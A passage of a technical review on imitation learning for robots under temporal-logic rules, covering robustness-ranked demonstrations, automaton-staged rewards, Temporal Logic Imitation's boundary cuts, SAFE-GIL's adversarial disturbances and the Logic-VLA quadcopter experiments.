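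Puranic and colleagues assume that the demonstrations accurately reflect what their demonstrators intended, and that at least one satisfies every requirement. The example meets the second condition, since A and B satisfy every requirement, but it fails the first if the demonstrators wanted to avoid the hole but had little room to do so. They also prove that a demonstration that is at least as good as another on every requirement never gets a lower score. This doesn't determine whether A or C should score higher, because each is better than the other on some requirement.

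The learned graphs led to policies similar to those from hand-drawn graphs, including in simulations of an industrial mobile robot. In a user study with a driving simulator, the learned orderings also matched the participants' own. However, for a safety rule that must hold, it seems safer to fix its position by hand and learn only the order of the desirable requirements.

PeGLearn can also use human ratings in place of robustness, which suits tasks such as tying a knot, where even an expert would struggle to write the formula. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead infers the STL formula from demonstrations.

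### Comparing the learner's runs with the demonstrations

In the original method, the reward stays fixed once the algorithm has computed it from the demonstrations. If all the demonstrations are mediocre, the reward may never favour anything much better. The 2023 extension updates it in a loop:

1. PeGLearn infers the graph and the reward from a set of stored runs, which at first are the demonstrations.
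2. The learner practises with this reward.
3. The new policy makes several runs, and the algorithm scores each of them.
4. If the new runs score higher overall than the stored ones, they replace them. In a variant, the algorithm merges the two sets and keeps only the runs that beat the old average.
5. The loop repeats until the stored runs stop improving or a set number of cycles is over.

Once the robot's own best runs have replaced all the demonstrations, the robot learns from those runs, and the demonstrations affect the reward only through what the robot has already learned from them.

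The score in step 3 is the sum of a run's robustness values minus λ times the sum of the differences between every pair of them. Puranic and colleagues call it the performance-graph advantage, because the differences are the labels on the arrows in the run's graph. They illustrate its purpose with two runs whose robustness values are (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1). Both sum to 4, but the differences sum to 6 in the first run and 2 in the second. With λ = 0.9, the setting in three of their four manipulation tasks, the first run scores −1.4 and the second, which is more balanced, scores 2.2.

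This preference for balance can give a better run a lower score. A run with values (3, 1, 1) is better than (2, 1, 1) on one requirement and equal on the others, yet it scores lower, at 1.4. Raising the best of *n* values by one unit adds 1 to the sum and *n* − 1 to the total of the differences, so the score falls whenever λ is greater than 1/(*n* − 1). To avoid this, λ must be below 0.5 with three requirements and below 1 with two, which is the number each of the four manipulation tasks had.

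Puranic and colleagues prove that each update raises the average score of the stored runs. They assume that the formulas describe the task accurately, that at least one demonstration satisfies all of them, and that the learner keeps exploring. The proof doesn't establish that the loop ends at the best possible policy.

### Manipulation results and flawed demonstrations

The robots were simulated, and each task had five demonstrations. The last two columns show how many demonstrations other methods used to learn the same task:

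| Task | Practice steps | Success in tests | Inverse reinforcement learning | Other imitation methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm to a target pose | 200,000 | over 99% | 50 | 50 |
| Move a surgical robot to a needle | 250,000 | over 99% | 100 | 100 |
| Place a cube | 10 million | 96% | 16 | 20 |
| Open a door | 5 million | 100% | 16 | 100 |

For the needle, the success of the earlier methods drops sharply with only ten demonstrations. The lead on the cube and the door is less certain. OPIRL, an inverse method, learned both tasks with 4 to 16 demonstrations, though its training on the door was much less stable with 4. The fair comparison on the door is therefore between 5 demonstrations with stable training and 4 with unstable training, rather than between 5 and 16. The demonstrations also came from reinforcement-learning agents rather than people. Those agents were trained with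 a reward that an expert had designed, although avoiding such reward design is a main reason for using demonstrations.

Four of the five cube demonstrations and three of the five door demonstrations succeeded. Discarding the failures would have left only three door demonstrations, whereas ranking keeps all five and can use the failures to show the robot what to avoid. Behaviour cloning has no good way to do this. Giving a flawed demonstration a small weight in the training loss still moves the policy towards the flawed actions, though less strongly. A negative weight would push the policy away from those actions without indicating what to do instead, which a robot that learns by trial and error can find out for itself.

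A failed demonstration's usefulness as a warning depends on which states get the negative reward. If only the states near the hole get it, the rest of C's route stays attractive wherever A or B also passed. Penalizing the whole route also penalizes the start, where C did nothing wrong. Puranic and colleagues don't report a run without the failed demonstrations, so we can't tell how much these contributed.

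The cube task also shows that the learner can go beyond the demonstrations. When the target was above the table, the robot picked the cube up. When it was on the table, the robot pushed or dragged the cube there, which Puranic and colleagues describe as possibly a new behaviour. The formula required only that the cube reach the target quickly, so pushing satisfied it as well as carrying did.

### Following the stages of an automaton

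A score for a whole run gives little guidance when a task has several steps, because a robot that completes two of three steps and one that completes none both fail. In *Imitation Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (NeurIPS 2025), Fan and Zhu track progress through the steps. They translate an LTL formula into an automaton with a small number of stages, and events in the world move the robot from one stage to another.

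One task is to visit a red, a yellow and a green zone in that order, repeatedly, without touching a blue one. The automaton starts in a stage that waits for red. Reaching red moves it to a stage that waits for yellow, and reaching yellow moves it to one that waits for green. Reaching green moves it to an accepting stage, after which the round begins again. Touching blue at any time leads to a dead end. A run satisfies the formula if it reaches the accepting stage infinitely often.

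Demonstrations are finite even when the task repeats indefinitely, and in such tasks Fan and Zhu's demonstrations reach the accepting stage at most twice. Ordinary imitation can then fail because the robot stays near the accepting stage instead of completing the round and starting another. In the method Fan and Zhu build on, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's, and the learner gets a reward for states that resemble the expert's. States near the accepting stage look especially expert-like, so the robot can collect reward by staying there.

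To fix this, the algorithm cuts every demonstration and every run of the learner at each visit to the accepting stage, and treats each piece as a separate attempt to get there. It also sets the value of arriving to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which a reward is multiplied for each step it is delayed. The paper uses a γ of 0.99, which makes arriving worth 100. Hovering nearby earns less than 1 per step, so its total discounted reward stays below 100 even if it continues forever.

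Each stage also has its own discriminator. It learns to separate runs that got past the stage from runs that got stuck there or hit a dead end. The reward in a given stage is

(stage number + tanh(*f*)/3) / number of stages to complete,

where *f* is the discriminator's output and tanh keeps the second term between −1/3 and 1/3. In the three-zone task, the reward lies between −0.11 and 0.11 while the robot is looking for red, between 0.22 and 0.44 while it is looking for yellow, and between 0.56 and 0.78 while it is looking for green. The ranges never overlap, so progress always pays more than staying in an earlier stage.

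The method sorts the learner's own runs by how far they got. A run that reached yellow and then missed green is a good example for the first two discriminators and a bad one for the third. The method therefore needs fewer demonstrations. Five were enough in the main experiments, and using the full sets of 15 to 111 made a noticeable difference only in two difficult tasks.

Fan and Zhu tested nine simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. On a circular track, their car completed three to four laps in 500 steps, while earlier reinforcement-learning methods for LTL had difficulty completing one. Their method clearly outperformed three imitation methods on repeating tasks. It couldn't solve the track without the cutting step. The results are discounted counts of visits to the accepting stage, so they don't show success rates or how often the robot broke a rule.

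Separate discriminators helped in every task of the ablation except one, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to do repeated front flips. In that task, the method accepted runs as good examples when the robot only just stood up on its back legs and lacked the momentum to continue. Because an LTL stage is either complete or not, it can't rank a bare success below a comfortable one. A robustness value could at least have done that, but only if the formula measured something related to momentum.

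The two lines of work also differ in how they treat flawed demonstrations. Fan and Zhu state that their method is not designed for them, and the expert runs they used all reached an accepting stage. (Their conference slides do speak of "suboptimal demonstrations", apparently because each one visits the accepting stage only once or twice.)

### The cost of practice

Unlike behaviour cloning, all of these methods need long practice by trial and error. The door task took 5 million steps at 20 steps per second, or about 69 hours of robot time. Simulating this took 6.5 hours on one computer, and the cube task took almost 11. On a real robot, someone would also have to close the door after each of at least 10,000 attempts. Fan and Zhu's continuous tasks needed between 400,000 and a million steps. The robot also breaks its rules during practice, because a negative reward discourages a violation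 only after the robot has tried it or something similar.

Letting the learner practice reduces covariate shift without the expert labels that DAgger needs, because the learned reward scores the states the learner reaches. But in states far from every demonstration and every stored run, that reward is extrapolated.

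## Disturbing the robot near a constraint while it is being taught

Recordings of a careful expert contain little about where a rule's limit lies or how to get back from it, however well the recordings are ranked. Two methods get this information by deliberately pushing the robot towards the limit. In Temporal Logic Imitation, people shove the robot while it carries out what it has learned, and each failure marks part of the limit. In SAFE-GIL, a program disturbs the robot while the expert controls it, so the recordings include the expert's recoveries.

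### Soup scooping as a sequence of modes

In *Temporal Logic Imitation*, Wang, Figueroa and colleagues (2023) taught a robot arm to scoop soup from one bowl and carry it to another, using red beads as the soup. Three sensors detect whether the spoon is touching the soup, whether it holds any, and whether it has arrived at the second bowl. All situations with the same sensor readings form a mode. A successful run passes through four modes: reaching, scooping, transporting and done.

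An LTL formula lists which mode may follow which:

- From reaching, the robot may stay there or move on to scooping.
- From scooping, it may stay, fall back to reaching or move on to transporting.
- From transporting, it may stay, fall back to either earlier mode or finish.
- Once done, it stays done.

The formula also requires the robot to reach "done" eventually. Software translates it into an automaton, which chooses the next mode after every sensor reading. If the spoon comes out of the soup empty, the sensor readings indicate the reaching mode instead of transporting, and the automaton makes the robot scoop again. The demonstrations contain only forward changes between modes, so the formula has to supply the others, such as this return to reaching.

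This formula describes how to recover from a spill but does not forbid spills, so a run in which the robot spills its soup three times and delivers the fourth spoonful satisfies it.

### Why a stable policy can still spill

Each mode has its own motion policy, a function that gives a velocity for every position and tilt of the spoon. The policy is a weighted mix of linear systems that all pull towards one target point, *x*\*. Training fits the policy to the demonstrations while requiring the Lyapunov function V(*x*) = (*x* − *x*\*)ᵀP(*x* − *x*\*), a kind of squared distance from the target, to fall at every moment, so the spoon heads back to the target wherever someone pushes it. The target is the average of the points where the demonstrations left the mode, which puts the target on the border with the next mode.

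This guarantees that the robot reaches the target, but not that it takes a safe route. Suppose V is the squared distance to the target plus the squared tilt of the spoon, with distance measured in units of 10 cm and tilt in units of 10°. A spoon 50 cm away and tilted by 10° has a V of 26. If the policy moves it to 30 cm away and tilts it to 30°, V falls to 18, as the constraint requires. But if soup spills at a tilt of 20°, it has spilled before the spoon reaches the target.

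Wang and colleagues call this an invariance failure, because the robot left its mode without reaching the next one. It happens mostly where there are no demonstrations, for instance after a shove. The automaton can't fix this alone, because when it sends the arm back for more soup, the policy may carry the new spoonful along the same route and spill it again, and this can repeat forever.

### Turning each failure into a boundary

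The robot doesn't know in advance at what tilt the soup falls off. It finds out when a sensor reading changes, and the algorithm then does three things:

1. It looks up the last position at which the spoon was still in the mode.
2. It places a flat plane, called a cut, through this position. The target, the point where the robot entered the mode and the last positions from earlier failures must all lie on the inner side. Among the planes that meet this condition, the algorithm picks the one closest to the target.
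3. From then on, it reduces any motion that would cross the cut.

In step 3, the algorithm splits the policy's velocity into a part that points directly away from the target and a part parallel to the nearest cut. It multiplies the outward part by 1 − Γ, where Γ grows with the distance from the target and equals 1 at the cut. Suppose the policy moves the spoon outwards at 4 cm/s and parallel to the cut at 3 cm/s. Where Γ is 0.5, the outward speed drops to 2 cm/s. At the cut, the outward speed is zero and the spoon slides along the cut at 3 cm/s. The algorithm doesn't change motion that points inwards.

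A person can also cause a cut by pushing the spoon over the edge. Such a push improves the estimate of the boundary but doesn't reveal a fault in the policy. In either case, nobody has to demonstrate the right action, whereas with DAgger the expert would have to provide one.

### The proof and its assumptions

The proof has to establish that the robot stays in each mode until it reaches the next. It begins by checking that the cuts do not spoil the policy's guarantee of arrival. If *f* is the original velocity, *v* its outward part and *r* the direction away from the target, then the corrected policy changes V at the rate

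∇V · *f* − Γ · *v* · (∇V · *r*)

The first term is negative because the original policy is stable. Moving directly away from the target always raises V, so ∇V · *r* is positive, and *v* is never negative where the correction applies. The correction therefore only makes V fall faster. An ordinary neural network has no such V. When a cut cancels the network's outward motion, there may be no motion left, and the robot then stops at the cut.

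The rest of the argument links the modes together. The automaton only produces plans that satisfy the formula. Each target lies on the border with the next mode, so the policy gets there, and the cuts keep it inside the current mode on the way. If a shove causes a mode change that no demonstration contained, the robot still has a policy for the mode it lands in. Wang and colleagues conclude that the robot's motion satisfies the formula, under these assumptions:

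- Every mode is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Otherwise a flat plane might not separate a failure from the rest of the mode.
- The number of disturbances is finite, though each can be as large as one likes. Someone who never stops shoving can keep the robot from ever finishing.
- Disturbances lead only to modes that appear in the demonstrations. A spoon knocked out of the gripper is not covered.
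- The sensors detect every mode change correctly, and the formula describes the task.

The weakest step in the proof is its assumption, made without argument, that a finite number of disturbances needs only a finite number of cuts. It also gives no limit on that number. Flat cuts can leave gaps. For example, four cuts around a circular mode form a square whose corners may stick out of the circle. If the robot leaves the mode at a corner, it triggers another cut that improves the estimate, but only after another spill. The theorem is also stated for "any LTL specification", while the proof relies on a restricted class that excludes formulas of the form "eventually always".

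### From random shapes to a museum exhibit

Wang and colleagues first tested single modes, which were random convex shapes in a plane. They compared the stable policy with a behaviour-cloned neural network, both trained on one to three demonstrations. The robot started either on a demonstrated path or at a random distance from it, with a standard deviation of 5% or 30% of the workspace. A run succeeded if it reached the target without leaving the mode:

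| Policy | On the path | Small displacement | Large displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 88.9% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| Behaviour cloning with cuts | 91.9% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| Stable policy | 100% | 97.0% | 86.9% |
| Stable policy with cuts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stability alone accounts for most of the gain over behaviour cloning. The perfect score in the last row is partly due to the procedure, which added cuts until no sampled run left the mode. Four cuts were enough for the stable policy, while further cuts barely helped the neural network, and this difference is more informative than the perfect score.

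On the real arm, two demonstrations were enough for the scooping task. Six people who didn't know how the system worked then disturbed the robot in five trials each. In all 30 trials, it eventually carried at least one bead to the second bowl. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and some participants helped the robot instead of hindering it. The sensing was also less automatic than one would expect from the theory. Two sensors switched at hand-tuned distances from the bowls, and the third, which detected soup on the spoon, was either a camera that detected red or a person watching.

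For a second robot, which slides an object along an inspection track, the algorithm used 4 recorded failures to approximate the vertical boundary and 10 for the horizontal one. In another task, adding chicken and broccoli to a pot, editing the formula's list of allowed mode changes was enough to reverse the order of the ingredients or leave out the broccoli, with no new demonstrations.

Choosing the modes and their sensors by hand takes expertise. *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the steps of a task. A neural network then learns which situations belong to which step by comparing disturbed replays that succeeded with ones that failed. In *Giving Household Robots Common Sense*, a Tech Briefs interview about the system, Wang says one practical difficulty is that something has to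 reset the scene after the robot drops the marbles, before the next attempt.

### Disturbing the expert instead of the learner

Before SAFE-GIL, *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added random noise to the expert's actions, so that the robot drifted off course and the expert had to correct it. DART adjusts the noise to the learner's error. According to *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), it searches for the noise level at which the disturbed expert behaves most like the current policy. When people taught a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter this way, it performed 62% better on average than with behaviour cloning. Adding noise also reduces performance during training less than letting a half-trained policy take over. On a simulated humanoid, noise lowered the expert's reward by 5%, while the policies that DAgger executed during training scored 80% below the expert.

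But random noise pushes a robot away from a wall as often as towards it. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Feng and Bansal, 2024) treats the learner's future mistakes as if an adversary had chosen them, and injects the most dangerous ones as disturbances while the expert controls the robot. The robot carries out the sum of the expert's action and the disturbance, but the training data contains only the expert's action.

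The main example is a wheeled robot that moves at 1 m/s and can turn at up to 1 rad/s. Suppose an obstacle lies ahead on the left and the expert turns right at 0.4 rad/s. The disturbance adds 0.3 rad/s to the left, so the robot turns right at 0.1 rad/s and gets closer to the obstacle than the expert intended. The expert then steers right at 0.7 rad/s. The learner receives both commands, 0.4 rad/s in the first state and 0.7 rad/s in the more dangerous one. An undisturbed expert would never have reached that second state.

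### Computing the most dangerous push

The calculation starts from a function *l*(*x*) that is zero or negative in unsafe states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The smallest value of *l* during a run is the robustness of the STL formula "always *l* ≥ 0", although Ciftci and colleagues don't use temporal logic. A technique called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability then finds, for every state, how large this minimum can be if the controller does its best to keep it high and the disturbance does the most to lower it. In discrete time steps, the rule is

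V(*x*) = min { *l*(*x*), max over *u*, min over *d*, of V(next state) }

where *u* is the control and *d* the disturbance. A program applies the rule again and again on a grid of states until the values stop changing. If V is zero or less, the disturbance can cause a crash whatever the controller does. For the wheeled robot, the grid had about a million points and the computation took less than 25 seconds.

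The most dangerous push is the one that lowers V fastest. If the disturbance affects only steering, this is a full-strength turn left or right. In the navigation experiment, full strength was 60% of the robot's maximum turning rate. At every time step, SAFE-GIL multiplies the push by a random number between 0 and 1, so the average push is 30% of that maximum. This keeps the disturbance from forcing the robot into a crash too often. It also varies the data, which is useful because nobody knows beforehand how large the learner's mistakes will be.

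The calculation uses the best possible controller rather than the actual expert, because using the expert would require knowing its action throughout the state space. A state can therefore count as recoverable even though the expert would crash from it. Such crashes become common if the bound on the disturbance is too high. Ciftci and colleagues give no rule for choosing the bound, so the user has to know the expert well or adjust the bound while collecting data.

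### Results with few demonstrations

The wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and a model-predictive controller served as its expert. Ciftci and colleagues trained ten policies for each method and number of demonstrations. With SAFE-GIL, about 60% of the test runs succeeded after two demonstrations and about 87% after ten. Behaviour cloning needed more than 10 demonstrations to reach 60% and more than 20 to reach 87%. Gaussian and uniform random noise did about as well as behaviour cloning, so the direction of the disturbance seems to matter more than its presence. DAgger also had a lower success rate than SAFE-GIL, especially with little data.

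In the other test, a simulated Cessna had to taxi to the end of a runway using images from a camera on its wing. The expert was a simple controller that knew the plane's exact position. With two demonstrations, SAFE-GIL had a substantially higher success rate than all the alternatives. The disturbed expert had come close to the runway's side markings, so these recordings could teach the learner to turn back when the markings appear.

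These test situations favour the method because they measure recovery rather than ordinary taxiing. The demonstrations began up to 5 m from the centre line and up to 30° off course. The test runs began 5 to 7 m out and 30° to 60° off course, heading for the edge, and a disturbed expert spends more of its time in such positions. When the total number of recordings is fixed, making more of them near the edge leaves fewer for everything else. The SAFE-GIL data contained few examples of holding the centre line, so in successful runs the policy swerved from side to side and took up to about 10% longer than behaviour cloning. The wheeled robot's cost, which combines distance to the goal, closeness to obstacles and steering effort, rose by about 5%.

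### Using a simulator instead of equations

The grid limits SAFE-GIL to about five or six state variables, and the method needs equations for the robot's motion. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) replaces the grid with a search that needs only a simulator. At each time step, the search simulates several hundred random control sequences and keeps those that stay furthest from failure. Their weighted average gives the safest next action, and the disturbance pushes the robot in the opposite direction.

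To check this shortcut, Qiu and colleagues compared it with the grid method at 100,000 random states of the wheeled robot. They report a "low" mean squared error of 0.19. The disturbance can only be +0.5 or −0.5 rad/s here, so the squared error is 1 wherever the two methods disagree. If the reported error is in these units, the two methods gave opposite disturbances in about 19% of the states, which makes the approximation rougher than "low" suggests. It still worked well in the experiments.

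A simulated four-legged robot had to walk between obstacles using a laser scanner. Policies collided in 37% of runs when trained with disturbances of up to 30% of the maximum command, in 34% of runs with disturbances of up to 50%, and in 19% with disturbances of up to 70%. Random noise did not improve on behaviour cloning, while DART improved on it somewhat but still produced policies that collided more often than those trained with the adversarial disturbance.

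On a simulated racing car the bound was only 20%, and random noise did help. On a track new to all the policies, the car covered an average of 68 m with the adversarial disturbance, 49 m with Gaussian noise, 43 m with uniform noise and 26 m with behaviour cloning. DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning on the training track. Its expert steers towards the nearest waypoint, which works well close to the ideal line but poorly from the odd positions a learner gets into. A disturbed expert can have the same problem, but a moderate bound keeps the car closer to the line.

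A small real quadrotor with eight distance sensors completed 9 of 12 flights without a collision after training on demonstrations from a disturbed expert, compared with 3 of 12 after behaviour cloning. The cloned policy backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards even when a gap opened in front of it, because its training data contained hardly any backward flight. The disturbed expert often had to retreat and start again, so its demonstrations included this situation.

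### What each method asks for

Temporal Logic Imitation needs very few demonstrations, at most three in any of the experiments, but somebody has to define the modes, write the formula and set up a sensor for every mode change. People then have to provoke real failures and reset the scene, which is acceptable when a failure spills beads from a spoon but not when a car could hit a pedestrian.

SAFE-GIL makes the rule easier to write, since a description of the unsafe states is enough, but it makes the expert's job harder. A program can keep steering correctly while disturbances alter its commands by up to 60%, but a person might start to anticipate the disturbances and overcorrect. The data would then contain actions that make no sense once the disturbances stop. The experts in all the SAFE-GIL comparisons above were programs, though according to the *SAFE-GIL* project page, Ciftci, Chiu and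 colleagues have also applied the method to a real quadrotor with demonstrations by a human pilot. For most robots, a simulator is still the sensible place to collect such data.

The methods also need different information. Temporal Logic Imitation uses no equations of motion. It commands a velocity and relies on the arm's built-in controller to follow it, which suits a slow arm better than a racing car. SAFE-GIL needs the exact position of every obstacle and the robot's equations of motion, though its newer version can use a simulator instead of the equations. It needs these only while collecting data, so the finished policy can work from a camera or a few distance readings. By contrast, the soup robot needs its sensors and automaton whenever it runs.

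The rules the two methods can express hardly overlap. SAFE-GIL handles only "always stay out of the unsafe states", so it can't express rules about order, such as "scoop before you pour". Temporal Logic Imitation handles order and recovery, but it uses LTL, which can't express numerical margins or deadlines. SAFE-GIL also needs the boundary of the unsafe region beforehand, while Temporal Logic Imitation learns mode boundaries when the robot crosses them. Where a mode's boundary is known, leaving the mode too early could count as unsafe, and SAFE-GIL's disturbance could then produce demonstrations of how to stay inside, though neither group has tested this.

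## Sorting a robot foundation model's rollouts by formula: Logic-VLA

In most of the methods so far, the user fixes the specification before training, so a new rule means new data or a new policy. This gets expensive with a robot foundation model, a large network trained to carry out many tasks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, therefore make the STL formula an input that the user can change for every run. To train the network to follow it, they check randomly generated formulas against existing recordings and sort the recordings by the result. (One of them, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, also helped develop the method of ranking demonstrations by robustness.)

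### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "circle the table" and produces a short sequence of actions called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the model then produces the next one from new images. VLAs build on networks already trained on images and text, which helps them connect instructions with what the camera shows.

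Logic-VLA starts from a VLA called π0.5. In π0.5, a vision-language network with 2 billion parameters processes the images and the instruction, and a second network with 300 million parameters generates the actions by flow matching. The second network starts from random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form an action chunk. During training, it receives a recorded chunk mixed with random noise and predicts the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk. The squared error of this prediction is the flow-matching loss. A low loss on a chunk is a rough sign that the model would produce those actions itself.

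An instruction usually names the task but leaves open how to do it. A drone that circles the table as instructed may still fly too close to it or return to base after a deadline. An STL formula specifies how many metres away is safe, which an instruction like "keep a safe distance" leaves open.

### Labelling old flights with new formulas

The recordings in the experiment were 3,000 simulated quadcopter flights through ten warehouses. Each followed one of six instructions to visit certain regions in a given order. These were prepared reference flights rather than the VLA's own rollouts, though Wang and colleagues say that rollouts would also work. Logic-VLA turns the flights into training data in five steps:

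1. A program generates a bank of formulas. A template fixes the structure, such as "eventually A, and always B", and the program fills in random thresholds and time windows.
2. A monitor, the RTAMT tool mentioned earlier, computes the robustness of recorded flights for these formulas.
3. The program groups flights that share an instruction, a warehouse and a formula, and that start close together.
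4. Flights that clearly satisfy the formula become demonstrations labelled with it.
5. Where possible, the program pairs each of these with flights from the same group that clearly violate the formula.

Suppose five flights visit the same regions from nearly the same start and reach maximum heights of 2.7, 2.4, 2.02, 1.6 and 1.2 m in the first 10 s. For the formula "eventually, within 10 s, height ≥ 2 m", their robustness is +0.7, +0.4, +0.02, −0.4 and −0.8 m. If "clearly" means by at least 0.1 m, the first two flights become demonstrations, the third drops out, and each demonstration can be paired with either of the last two flights, which gives four possible pairs. For "always, from 0 to 10 s, height ≤ 2 m", the signs reverse, and the two lowest flights become the demonstrations. The same recordings can therefore be used to teach opposite behaviour for opposite formulas.

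The 3,000 flights produced 8,886 labelled demonstrations, so each flight appears about three times on average. The demonstrations cover 1,224 different formulas built from 87 templates. Of the demonstrations, 6,754 had at least one violating partner, which gave 13,494 pairs. The matching in step 3 matters because two flights in different warehouses would differ in many ways unrelated to the formula.

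The formulas in the experiment are simpler than the motivating examples. Every basic statement compares one of the drone's three coordinates with a number, so the formulas don't include "stay 2 m from the table". The templates nest "always" and "eventually" and join the parts with "and" or "or", but none uses "until". In principle, the monitor could sort the flights by distance to an object, and the trained model would have to judge that distance from its camera images, but the experiment doesn't test this.

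### How the formula reaches the model

A program converts the formula into a graph with one node for each operator and comparison. The node for "x ≥ 2" records the type of comparison, the signal *x* and the threshold 2, while the node for "eventually" records its time window. A small network, the encoder, passes information from the parts of the formula up to the operators that join them, then averages over all nodes. The result becomes a few extra tokens, which are vectors like those the VLA already uses for words and image regions. These tokens come after the images and the instruction in the VLA's input.

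The encoder's design comes from an earlier system called TeLoGraF, whose graphs also contained the positions and sizes of objects. Logic-VLA leaves these out, so the same formula can apply in any warehouse, but the model has to find the objects in its images.

Before it joins the VLA, the encoder trains with a second network to predict robustness. The encoder receives a formula, and the second network receives a recorded flight. They can predict the robustness only if the encoder's output retains the formula's thresholds, time windows and structure. Wang and colleagues then discard the second network and keep training the encoder along with the VLA.

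### Learning from satisfying flights, then from pairs

The first training stage is behaviour cloning with an additional input, a formula that the recorded flight satisfies.

These examples are all positive, so they give the model little information about which part of a flight the formula requires. The flight that climbs to 2.7 m satisfies "reach 2 m", "reach 1 m" and "stay below 4 m", and it may appear with all three, with the same recorded actions each time.

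The second stage therefore trains on the pairs. It uses a method called Identity Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. Such methods normally compare how probable each answer is under the model. These probabilities are expensive to compute for a flow-matching model, so Wang and colleagues compare losses instead. They keep a frozen copy of the model from the first stage as a reference and compute

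*q*⁺ = reference loss − current loss, on the satisfying flight

*q*⁻ = reference loss − current loss, on the violating flight

margin = β · (*q*⁺ − *q*⁻)

where β is a scaling factor. Training moves the margin towards a fixed target instead of making it as large as possible, which limits how far the model departs from the reference.

The margin can be positive even when the model fits the satisfying flight worse than before. Suppose the reference losses are 0.20 on the satisfying flight and 0.22 on the violating one. If the current losses are 0.19 and 0.25, then *q*⁺ is 0.01, *q*⁻ is −0.03 and the margin is 0.04β. Losses of 0.24 and 0.30 give the same margin, although the loss on the satisfying flight is now above its reference value of 0.20. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever the current loss on the satisfying flight exceeds the reference loss. The excess is zero in the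 first case and 0.04 in the second.

All these losses are averages over several moments sampled from the flight, because a single chunk usually can't satisfy or violate a formula. For example, a flight that reaches 2 m in time and one that doesn't may both include a stretch of level flight at 1.5 m. Marking this stretch as bad because it comes from the violating flight would teach the model to avoid it even where it is correct. In the average, moments where the two flights have identical actions cancel out, because the algorithm evaluates both with the same images and the same noise.

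The average still doesn't show which moment was decisive. If the violating flight also passed a shelf on the other side, that difference counts too, and only many pairs can even it out. The shared images may cause another problem, because they always come from the satisfying flight. Once the flights are several metres apart, the violating flight's actions no longer suit those images, so the model could learn to reject those actions without using the formula. Wang and colleagues don't report how much this matters.

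### The quadcopter results

The evaluation used three benchmarks. Each case combines an instruction, a warehouse and a formula, and every model flew it from ten starting positions:

- *Seen* has 60 cases with formulas from the training data.
- *Unseen Parameter* has 99 cases that use the 87 training templates with new thresholds and time windows.
- *Unseen Structure* has 56 cases with formulas from three templates that training never used.

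That makes 600, 990 and 560 flights per model. Wang and colleagues compared Logic-VLA with the same VLA trained on the flights without formulas, and with a version that had only the first stage. Another alternative adds a term to the first stage's loss that rewards higher robustness, with either a normal or a doubled weight. The table gives the share of flights that satisfied the formula, then the share that completed the instructed task:

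| Model | Seen | Unseen Parameter | Unseen Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 41.3%, 90.5% | 50.0%, 93.9% | 56.8%, 89.3% |
| First stage only | 61.7%, 87.2% | 59.5%, 91.2% | 64.5%, 85.2% |
| Robustness in the loss | 76.2%, 68.5% | 71.1%, 75.9% | 77.5%, 68.6% |
| Robustness in the loss, doubled | 78.8%, 45.0% | 72.1%, 47.4% | 81.8%, 42.0% |
| Logic-VLA, both stages | 82.0%, 89.0% | 74.8%, 92.2% | 82.0%, 87.5% |

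Logic-VLA satisfied the formula more often than the model that gets no formula, by 40.7 percentage points on the training formulas and by 24.8 and 25.2 points on the other two benchmarks, while task success fell by only 1.5 to 1.8 points. On the training formulas, each stage raised formula satisfaction by about 20 points. On the other two benchmarks, the first stage added 9.5 and 7.7 points and the second added 15.3 and 17.5, so the violating flights were especially useful for new formulas. The second stage also recovered about half of the task success lost in the first. The experiments don't include the second stage alone or without its penalty.

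The model without a formula already satisfied about half of the formulas by chance, and more of them on Unseen Structure than on Seen. Logic-VLA's identical scores of 82.0% on those two sets are therefore a smaller improvement on Unseen Structure. It eliminated 69% of the other model's violations on Seen, 50% on Unseen Parameter and 58% on Unseen Structure. The test of generalisation to new structures is also narrow, because there are only three and they use the same operators as the training templates.

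Rewarding robustness directly was almost as effective at satisfying the formulas, but with the doubled weight more than half of the flights failed their task. A likely reason is that the reward keeps growing after the formula is satisfied. On Seen, the doubled version had an average robustness of 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA, so it often went well beyond the threshold. Innes and Ramamoorthy's constraint loss, which is zero once the path satisfies the rule, might have done less harm to task performance, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare Logic-VLA with a loss of that kind.

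Logic-VLA also tests the encoder's contribution. With only the first training stage, skipping the encoder's separate training lowered satisfaction from 61.7% to 46.7% on Seen and from 59.5% to 53.0% on Unseen Parameter, barely better than with no formula. A version with no encoder, which read the formula as text within the instruction, reached 66.5% on Seen and 70.1% on Unseen Parameter after both stages. On Unseen Parameter, this was about four fifths of Logic-VLA's gain, which suggests that the sorted data matters more there than the graph.

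Ten flights of the same case are likely to turn out alike, so the standard error of a satisfaction rate is between about 1.5 and 5 points. The gains over the model without a formula are far larger than this error, but the 0.2-point lead over the doubled robustness reward on Unseen Structure is well within it. Wang and colleagues also don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

The goal was to satisfy the formula and complete the task in the same flight, but the paper reports the two rates separately. On Seen, the rates were 82.0% and 89.0%, so between 71% and 82% of the flights did both.

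### What Logic-VLA takes for granted

The data must already contain suitable runs. A formula produces no demonstrations if no recorded flight satisfies it, and no pairs if every flight does. If none of the recorded flights had climbed above 2 m within 10 s, the model would have to generalise from other formulas. Collecting rollouts from the original VLA may not help much, since a policy trained on these flights will mostly repeat them. Keeping only successful flights as demonstrations also favours situations where success is easy.

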